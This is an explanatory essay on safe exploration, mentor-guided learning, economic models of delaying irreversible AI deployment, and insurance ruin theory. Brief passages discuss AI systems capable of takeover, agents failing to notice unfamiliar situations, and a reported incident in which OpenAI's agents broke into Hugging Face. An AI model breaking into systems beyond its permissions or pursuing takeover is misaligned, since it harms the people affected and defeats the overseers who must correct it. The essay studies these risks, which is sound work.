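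A learner can make many mistakes and still meet this standard, but not if it falls into a trap, meaning a state after which it can earn only poor rewards. Suppose the best policy earns one point per round, and in round 10 the learner falls into a trap where it earns nothing. It then loses a point in every later round, so its average loss per round approaches one point.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways around this problem. One assumes that there are no traps. The other divides time into episodes and returns the learner to the start after each one, like a video game that restarts when the player dies. Theorists call an environment ergodic if the learner can get from any state to any other, a narrower use of the word than Peters's. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) says that in such an environment "any mistake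 can be forgiven eventually".

A less obvious way around the problem is to judge the learner only against the best it could still do from its current position. A robot that has fallen off a cliff would score well if no other robot could do better from the bottom, because the fall itself isn't counted.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where the learner earns a point in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns nothing forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version of it.

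The learner takes the first action with some probability *p*. If that action leads to Heaven, the learner's expected regret over the next *T* rounds is (1 − *p*)*T*. If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is *pT*. These add up to *T*, so the expected regret is at least *T*/2 in at least one of the two worlds. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the two worlds look identical until the learner acts, and afterward it is too late to use what it has learned.

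Adding a third action that always paid half a point would not reduce regret either. A learner that always took it would have a regret of *T*/2 in both worlds, the same as the average from tossing a coin between Heaven and Hell. Most people would much prefer the half point if Hell meant extinction, so regret is a poor measure of the value of caution.

Thorough exploration can be fatal even when the learner has many chances. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to end up acting as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. They prove that such an agent will almost surely be destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the environment doesn't offer nearly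 perfect rewards forever.

Such an agent can never rule out that something it has tried a thousand times would bring endless reward on the next attempt. It therefore has to keep trying everything, including whatever might destroy it. If each dangerous attempt carries at least some fixed risk of destruction, the agent is bound to be destroyed eventually. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

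### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel use two examples to introduce the idea of exploring only where one can return. A beginner with a model helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again, keeping it low enough that switching it off would do no damage. Skiers avoid a valley that has no lift back up. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, an exploration plan has safety level *δ* if an agent recalled at an unannounced time could get back to its starting point with probability at least *δ*.

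A list of forbidden places or actions can't keep an agent safe on its own, because an action may be safe once and dangerous when repeated. The agent also needs to know how to get back, not just that a way back exists. Suppose an explorer is certain that one of two paths leads home but doesn't know which, and can't undo a wrong choice. Setting out is unsafe even though a return route certainly exists. An AI developer is in much the same position if they are confident that some repair will work but don't know which and have time for only one.

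Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is computationally very hard, in general, to decide whether any plan meets a given safety level. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it rules out some safe plans. In their experiments, which included a map of Martian terrain, their cautious agent discovered more than standard methods did. A later method, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), explores outward from places known to be safe.

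These methods need some evidence about a place before the agent goes there. A rover can infer from the ground nearby that a slope is too steep. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can't gather such evidence itself, so it has to get it from someone else.

### Asking a mentor

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the learner faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives the learner's overall chance of survival. Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The learner never observes these chances, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was.

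In this model the total regret has to approach zero, which is much harder than keeping average regret low. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds is right 99 percent of the time, but if each mistake carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, it has only about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all.

According to the first theorem, if the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

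The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own right answer, so the learner can't learn about one section by asking about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 mistakes. In a typical version of the proof's example, each mistake has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is one in 40,000. The learner's chance of survival is then about *e*^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

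In the second theorem, both the total regret and the rate at which the learner asks the mentor go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows, provided certain conditions hold. The main conditions concern how far the learner can trust what it learned in similar situations and how complicated the mentor's policy may be.

Plaut and colleagues call the first condition local generalization. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action *a* in situation *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be what the mentor would do there. For any other situation *x′*, there must be a fixed number *L* such that

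|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

This condition means that borrowing the mentor's answer from a similar case adds little risk. A doctor who knows how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can probably treat a patient with a 3.1 mm spot the same way. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the condition fails, unless the learner's similarity measure puts the two spots far apart.

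The other condition is that an ordinary learner could learn the mentor's policy if mistakes were harmless. Take rules of the form "give this drug to everyone above a certain weight". Any one patient would get the drug under some of these rules and not under others. But with two patients, the lighter one never gets the drug unless the heavier one does too. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of cases where every combination of yes-or-no answers matches some rule in the class, so here it is 1. If the dimension is infinite, the class is so flexible that past answers may give no information about the next case.

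A finite VC dimension is enough if the cases arrive with some randomness. An opponent who chose each patient could keep picking weights ever closer to the cutoff, forcing the learner to guess each time. The class of rules then has to meet a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes anyone can force on a good learner. The weight rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

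The learner mostly follows a standard algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It also asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever a situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the learner is considering. The standard algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be. A learner that plans for more rounds sets a stricter threshold for what counts as familiar, so the total risk can fall even though there are more rounds in which to fail.

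Suppose a single number, such as weight, describes each situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds allow about 100 mistakes, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 1 percent. The learner asks for help in about 10 percent of rounds. If ten numbers describe each situation, the same formulas allow a total risk of 52 percent and requests for help in 72 percent of rounds. To reduce the risk to 1 percent, the learner would have to plan for about 10⁴² rounds. These are worst-case bounds, and a real learner might do much better, but the bounds offer little reassurance about complicated environments.

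### From survival to high reward

A learner that only has to survive may achieve very little, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards. Nobody resets the agent, and it may never see the same situation twice. Its regret is what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earns, with each following its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows by a point in every later round, even if it does well for an agent in Hell.

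Under similar conditions, the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both go to zero. The proof treats two kinds of harm separately, the harm from choosing worse actions than the mentor would and the harm from getting into worse situations. The second kind is harder to limit because one mistake can affect every later round. Plaut and colleagues show that it is at most *T* times the regret in the survival problem. If that regret goes to zero, so does the average shortfall per round.

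The agent never sees how dangerous its actions are, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The survival guarantee therefore covers many definitions of catastrophe at once, including reaching places the mentor would have avoided.

Kosoy had already proved a guarantee on rewards in environments with traps, but only for a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment. Kosoy's agent picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it seems and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent can then become better than its advisor and approach the best possible performance, whereas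 Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will nearly match the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, rely on pessimism instead of a measure of similarity. Their agent considers enough theories of the world to cover, say, 95 percent of its beliefs, and chooses the policy whose worst case across those theories is best. It turns to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option looks hopeless in the worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any given event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if the agent's designers couldn't have described it.

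For any event that has never happened, there is a theory of the world that fits everything the agent has seen but predicts that rewards will be zero forever once the event occurs. Past experience can't refute this theory, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent takes it into account and avoids the event.

In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as its mentor would from the agent's current situation, but there is no bound on how long this takes. The agent can be built only for very simple environments. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's whole path with the mentor's and give rates for how quickly the agent approaches the mentor's performance, but they have to assume local generalization, meaning that the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

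*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic approach. Its agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a huge loss is possible. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls too low, and at random times that become rarer. It can learn from several mentors and eventually does about as well as the best of them at almost every step. The safety guarantee covers only events with a short enough description, and this agent is also an idealization that no computer could run exactly.

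### Who could be society's mentor?

A surgeon can supervise a surgical robot because surgeons already know how to operate. Nobody has experience safely building AI far more capable than people. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen require a mentor who knows a safe action, but the mentor doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. For advanced AI, the safe action might be not building it yet. But if the mentor always waits, an agent that learns only to match its mentor will learn only to wait. Kosoy's agent could learn more, but only because its advisor sometimes takes the best action.

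A mentor who chooses the actions also protects against harm differently than an overseer who blocks bad ones. Cohen and Hutter warn that a sequence of actions may be too complicated for people to recognize as dangerous, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. This is a problem for the plan to have AI systems align their successors while people check the work.

An agent without a mentor may still have the option not to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either act, with limited possible gains and unlimited possible losses, or abstain and get zero. If it always acts in the first round without checking how familiar the situation is, its expected regret can be infinite. A cautious agent can learn by starting with familiar cases and abstaining where its evidence already shows that acting is harmful. But if every case is very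 unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn, because it can't find out by abstaining what would have happened if it had acted. An AI developer has an advantage over this agent because it can do research while it waits.

### Would anyone recognize an unfamiliar situation?

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how far a new situation is from earlier ones, but Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which detection failed, using agents like the one that kept going to where a coin used to be. Asking a supervisor for help consistently improved the agents' results. But when an agent's internal state determined whether it asked, it asked only after it had already made mistakes.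 The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so the agent couldn't notice that the coin had moved.

If an agent can send messages, delete records or move money, a question it asks late in a task may be useless. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that such an agent may make an unchecked assumption early in a task and base every later step on it, and that an early irreversible action can limit what anyone can correct afterward.

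People can make the same mistake. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue after the June alert could have acted as mentors, but they didn't recognize that they were dealing with something new.

### Do similar systems need similar precautions?

Local generalization is close to what OpenAI assumed in 2025 when it argued that each AI system is similar enough to the next for developers to learn about the next from the current one. Yudkowsky in effect denies this for the step to a system that could take over. Two systems might score almost the same on every test while only one is capable enough to succeed at a takeover, and precautions that were adequate for the less capable system might then fail fatally with the other. As with the X-ray, a better measure of similarity would put the two systems far apart. But to construct that measure, developers would have to know roughly how capable a system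 must be to take over before they built one.

The theorems also assume a single learner that asks whenever it should and then does what the mentor would do. AI development involves many companies and governments. Any of them can go ahead without asking, and even a perfect mentor would not protect one that did.

Society may be better off than these agents in one important respect, though. The agent in the 2025 paper learns only from its mentor's answers, and Plaut and colleagues note that people also learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Someone who survives serious food poisoning is more careful with food afterward. Developers rely heavily on this kind of learning, so the theorems can't show that they will fail. But it would help them avoid a fatal error only if survivable errors gave some sign of the danger, as a mild case of food poisoning is a sign that a deadly one is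 possible.

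## How do economists weigh learning against irreversible harm?

A learner that might not survive a mistake may still be able to wait until it knows more, but people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when society should make a change it can't undo, such as developing a wild area. They showed that people who expect to learn more should sometimes hold back even when the expected benefits of going ahead exceed the expected costs. If people leave the land alone, they can still develop it later. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

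### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it pays 10 in each period that people use it, and there are two periods. If it is unsafe, deploying it causes a permanent loss of 100 and brings no benefit. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose that people who wait one period will learn for free whether the technology is safe. They give up the first period's benefits but never deploy an unsafe technology, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than deploying now is worth. With these payoffs, deploying now beats never deploying if the chance of harm is below about 17 percent, but waiting is best once that chance is above about 9 percent.

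If information comes only from use, people learn nothing by waiting one period, and deploying then would be worth 9 − 10 = −1. They would do better never to deploy, so waiting is worth 0, and deploying now is the best choice.

A small trial may offer a way out. Suppose people use the technology at one-tenth of full scale in the first period, which cuts both the benefit and the possible loss to a tenth and reveals whether the technology is safe. The trial is worth

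0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9

This is almost as good as free information, but it assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm. If even a small trial could cause the whole loss of 100, as the release of a contagious virus might, the same plan would be worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1.

If the harm is instead a reversible loss of 10, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, and waiting for free information is still worth 9. People who expect to correct AI failures as they appear assume something like this case, and they are right about any failure that fits it.

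### When knowledge comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, in which industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), every industry using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

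In this model, people learn as time passes. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however many industries have adopted the technology. An industry should adopt it once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves the industry stuck. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the industries that would suffer least. If every industry switched at once and disaster struck, many would be unable to go back.

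In the paper's numerical example, people start out 20 percent sure that a disaster is coming, and one that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The model's formula gives these results for a new technology that improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year:

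| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Industries that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The technology that improves faster should attract its first users earlier but take longer to spread, reaching every industry after almost 60 years instead of about 40. It spreads more slowly because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so industries that can't stop using it lose more. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less.

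Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong industries first. For example, disinformation could be profitable for social media companies even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology at different rates in different industries, or banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

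The model does not include extinction, and a disaster in it damages only the industries that use the technology. If an AI system could harm everyone, including people who had never used it, keeping it out of most industries would provide much less protection than it does in the model.

### When knowledge comes from use

The case for delay also depends on people being able to learn about a technology's harms without using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models what happens if they can't. The model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm.

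Suppose AI yields 10 per period but may also do 50 of damage. People who can't learn whether it is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. But if people can drop AI after finding that it is harmful, they should adopt it fully even at 30 percent. On average, they lose 5 in the first period and gain 7 in the second, because they continue only if AI has turned out to be safe.

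If people can't reverse adoption, a larger trial is more likely to reveal harm but leaves them with more of the technology if it is harmful. Being able to learn from use makes optimists more cautious and can make moderate pessimists bolder. With the same payoffs and a 15 percent chance of harm, people who can learn do best to start by adopting AI at about 71 percent of full scale, while people who can't learn would adopt it fully. At a 22 percent chance of harm, people who can learn do best to start at about 44 percent of full scale, while people who can't would avoid AI altogether.

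Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for many products, such as medicines. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short test might show that a chatbot makes it easier to cheat on homework, but not whether students would eventually learn more from it.

People can also prepare for what they might discover. In Gans's model, if people can reverse adoption, better ways to limit damage reduce the benefit of rushing to find harm early. Gans also recommends funding several AI designs, so that there is an alternative if the leading one proves harmful. Military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, possibly at the expense of safer ones.

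Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and associates fears of catastrophe with more advanced AI. The case for learning from use is fairly strong for the first group of harms, but it doesn't extend to failures that give no clear warning before they cause ruin.

### Limits on experimentation

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning from its experiments with a technology, or even whether it can learn anything. They find that the policy that does best in the worst case is to charge the company a fixed fee and let it experiment freely up to a hard limit. Since the fee doesn't rise with more research below the limit, the company has no reason to ignore bad news to save money.

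The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a technology would gain 10 if safe and cost society 100 if unsafe, but the company would bear only 50 of that cost. The company wants to continue as long as the chance of harm is below about 17 percent, while society would want it to stop above about 9 percent. If a run without disasters lowers the estimated chance from 25 to 15 percent, the company continues, although a regulator with the same information would stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a steady tax on research without a hard limit, the harm from weak optimism can be arbitrarily large.

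In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. Using the technology at higher levels reveals more about it, and so does waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. A regulator caps the level in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. It chooses the caps by working out how fast it would raise the level if it controlled the technology itself.

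This policy provably gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns, as long as the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. If even such a company chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something that would worry the regulator too. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also provably the only policy that gives this guarantee and that the regulator would always want to keep. Companies therefore have less reason to hope that the regulator will give in.

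The guarantee is that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology, but an overoptimistic regulator would set the caps too high. The model also has only one company and assumes the regulator can enforce the caps. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The lack of serious harm up to then was weak evidence that going ahead had been safe, though they are right that people learned from building the systems.

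### A gamble at known odds

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify, but leaves out learning. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain.

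As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, which gives logarithmic utility, people should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, at a 33 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. (Jones counts extinction as a finite loss, so logarithmic utility doesn't rule out every risk here, as it does for a Kelly bettor.)

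If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it costs 12 percent of consumption, and for all of these values of γ, people shouldn't use AI at all. Since nobody can tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one, the model is little practical help in deciding when to stop.

Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI. The highest acceptable risk depends on whether AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year or makes consumption infinite at once, and on whether it also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year:

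| γ | Fast growth | Fast growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve people's lives. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Extinction and disease both shorten people's lives, so Jones can compare them directly.

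But the model compares using AI now with never using it. Over ten years, a yearly death rate of 1 percent kills about an additional 5 percent of the population compared with a rate of 0.5 percent. If ten years of safety work cut the risk of extinction by more than about 5 percentage points, then by this rough estimate waiting would save lives even among people alive today. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can't reduce the risk any further. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people would be more cautious about extinction.

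### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

The right amount to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending could at most halve it. Spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation ignores future generations. Giving them modest weight raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of output.

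Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. By comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

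These results make a strong case for spending far more than people do now, provided there is useful work to fund. Jones doesn't identify that work. If safety researchers need experience with stronger models before they can make progress, a large budget today might achieve little.

### Could faster growth be safer?

Delay is dangerous if people are already living with a serious risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly hazard at each level of technology by the number of years spent there, then add up the results. If civilization spends 50 years in a stage with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is about 5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 2.5 percent.

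Faster growth also means people can afford to spend heavily on safety sooner, and people who expect a better future have more reason to protect it now. But the gain may be modest: in the simulation where the chance of long-term survival was about 65 percent, jumping ten years ahead raised that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from making new discoveries rather than living with old ones. If each discovery carries the same risk at any pace, speeding up brings the risks forward without changing their total, but the total rises if haste makes each discovery more dangerous.

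The main result also covers only an acceleration of all technology together. It doesn't cover, for example, faster progress in engineering viruses without faster progress in vaccines. A company that races to build stronger AI speeds up one technology, perhaps ahead of the safeguards it needs.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion partly because waiting is useful in their model. People learn more during a year's wait, and industries that haven't adopted the technology are safe in the meantime. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner already knows the hazard, so an extra year at a dangerous level only adds exposure.

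### Using the time for safety research

Time can also help people make a technology safer, even if they learn nothing new about how dangerous it was. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent for stronger models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

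Gan takes many of the risk estimates from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of it. Half of the hazard depends on how long the company spends at each level of ability, and the rest comes from each advance to a new level. Slowing down therefore prolongs exposure to the first kind of hazard but gives safety research more time before each advance. Safety knowledge reduces all later hazards, so it is most valuable early.

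The company can shift computing power to safety from serving customers or from developing stronger models. In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, and the company does much of the extra safety work early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting estimate. In both cases, the total hazard falls by nearly half without delaying stronger models. Letting the company also slow the development of those models improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

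Slowing down becomes more attractive if customers can't use much of the computing power freed when work on stronger models ends. It is also the cheaper choice for a company that devotes more than about 64 percent of its computing power to stronger models. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that slowing down might cost less than Gan's main case implies. Halving the share for stronger models would delay the final stage by only about four months, partly because the company's total computing power keeps growing.

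These results depend heavily on the assumption that safety research works. Gan set its effectiveness by judgment rather than measurement, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. A regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models stronger, and some research does both. Even if the numbers are right, a 51 percent risk is far above every limit in Jones's table for γ of 2 or 3. A 14 percent risk would be within those limits only if AI also greatly lengthened people's lives.

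### Proposals to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The proposal would also limit which models companies can use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

Anthropic's chief executive takes a similar position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He also takes seriously the harm that delay can cause, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That is a fair objection to models such as Jones's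 first one, in which nobody can change the odds.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public when Amodei published the first essay, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to it. The economic models support Karpf's concern, because companies that bear only part of the harm will tend to choose too fast a pace. Amodei also proposes legislation, so his plan doesn't rely only on companies restraining themselves.

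### Before, during or after exposure

The advice from these models differs largely because information arrives at different times. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn before they expose themselves to irreversible harm, which favors waiting. In Gans's model, people learn during exposure, so a partial trial can be worthwhile if the harm stays partial too. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit allows for both. In the models by Jones, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and by Gan, the planner knows the odds from the start, so nobody waits for news about the danger, and delay is useful only if people use the time to reduce the risk.

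With an AI system that could take over, people might get decisive information only after they are exposed to the risk, though tests on weaker systems could provide some information beforehand. Suppose that in the two-period example, waiting one period allows a test that catches an unsafe technology with probability *d*. Waiting gives up an average of 9 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × *d* × 100, or 10*d*. Waiting is therefore better than deploying now only if the test catches more than 90 percent of unsafe technologies.

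A much weaker test is enough to justify delay when the possible loss is ruin. Suppose a safe technology would pay 10 a period for 1,000 periods, and ruin would cost as much as all those benefits, or 10,000. Delaying one period still costs 9, but it now avoids an expected loss of 1,000*d*. Even a test that catches only 1 percent of unsafe technologies avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is worth waiting for. Once another period of testing would reveal nothing new, waiting is worthwhile only if people are using the time to make the technology safer. Otherwise, it costs 9 a period and gains nothing.

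## What does insurance theory say about losses that can ruin the insurer?

Insurers are paid to take on other people's risks, and a bad enough year can bankrupt them. Actuaries, who calculate risks and premiums, have therefore studied ruin for more than a century. They mostly take the risk as given and ask how much money an insurer needs to survive it, whereas economists who study delay ask whether to take a risk now or later.

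### The Cramér-Lundberg model

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced the standard model in 1903, and the mathematician Harald Cramér later developed it. An insurer starts with capital *u* and collects premiums at a steady rate *c*. Claims arrive at random times and vary in size. If *S*(*t*) is the total of all claims up to time *t*, the insurer's capital is then

*U*(*t*) = *u* + *ct* − *S*(*t*)

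Ruin happens the first time the insurer's capital falls below zero. If an average of *λ* claims arrive per year and the average claim is *m*, an insurer that charges *λm* or less per year will eventually go bankrupt however much capital it starts with, like a gambler in a fair or unfavorable game. If it charges more, its capital tends to grow and it may survive forever.

Lundberg also found an upper limit on the chance of ruin. If very large claims are rare enough, the chance is at most

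*e*^(−*Ru*)

where *R* is a positive number that depends on the premiums and the claims. Each extra unit of capital multiplies this limit by the same fraction, so safety is fairly cheap.

The limit can be proved by giving the insurer a score of *e*^(−*R* × capital), which is close to zero when the insurer has a lot of capital and above 1 when its capital is negative. *R* is the value that keeps the average score the same from one claim to the next. With starting capital *u*, the score starts at *e*^(−*Ru*), so its later average must also be *e*^(−*Ru*). If the chance of ruin were higher than *e*^(−*Ru*), the cases of ruin alone would push the average above that value, because each has a score above 1.

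For example, suppose claims are exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and premiums are 20 percent above expected claims. The chance that a claim exceeds *x* is then *e*^(−*x*), and *R* must satisfy (1 − *R*)(1 + 1.2*R*) = 1, so *R* equals 1/6. With capital of 30, the limit on the chance of ruin is *e*^(−5), or 0.67 percent. The exact chance is the limit divided by 1.2, or about 0.6 percent.

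### When one claim can be enormous

Now suppose the average claim is still 1, but the chance that a claim exceeds *x* is (1 + *x*)⁻². Actuaries call such claims heavy-tailed, because the chance of a very large one falls slowly as size increases. About one claim in 1,000 exceeds 30, compared with one in ten trillion for the exponential insurer.

Lundberg's limit doesn't apply here. However small *R* is, the largest claims make the average score infinite. Actuaries use an approximation instead, which is accurate when the insurer has a lot of capital. They take the average amount by which a claim exceeds *u*, counting smaller claims as zero, and divide it by the safety margin in the premiums. In this example, the average excess is 1/(1 + *u*) and the margin is 0.2, so the chance of ruin is about

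5/(1 + *u*)

To be as safe as the exponential insurer with capital of 30, the heavy-tailed insurer needs roughly 900.

| Chance of ruin | Capital needed with exponential claims | Capital needed with heavy-tailed claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | about 500 |
| 0.1% | 40 | about 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 54 | about 50,000 |

Higher premiums don't help the heavy-tailed insurer much either. Doubling the safety margin from 20 to 40 percent makes ruin about 40 times less likely for the exponential insurer with capital of 30, but only half as likely for the heavy-tailed insurer with 900.

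The insurer with exponential claims usually fails after a long run of bad luck, so a real insurer would see its capital shrinking and could raise premiums or stop selling policies. When claims are heavy-tailed, a single claim usually causes most of the loss, and the insurer may have looked financially sound the day before.

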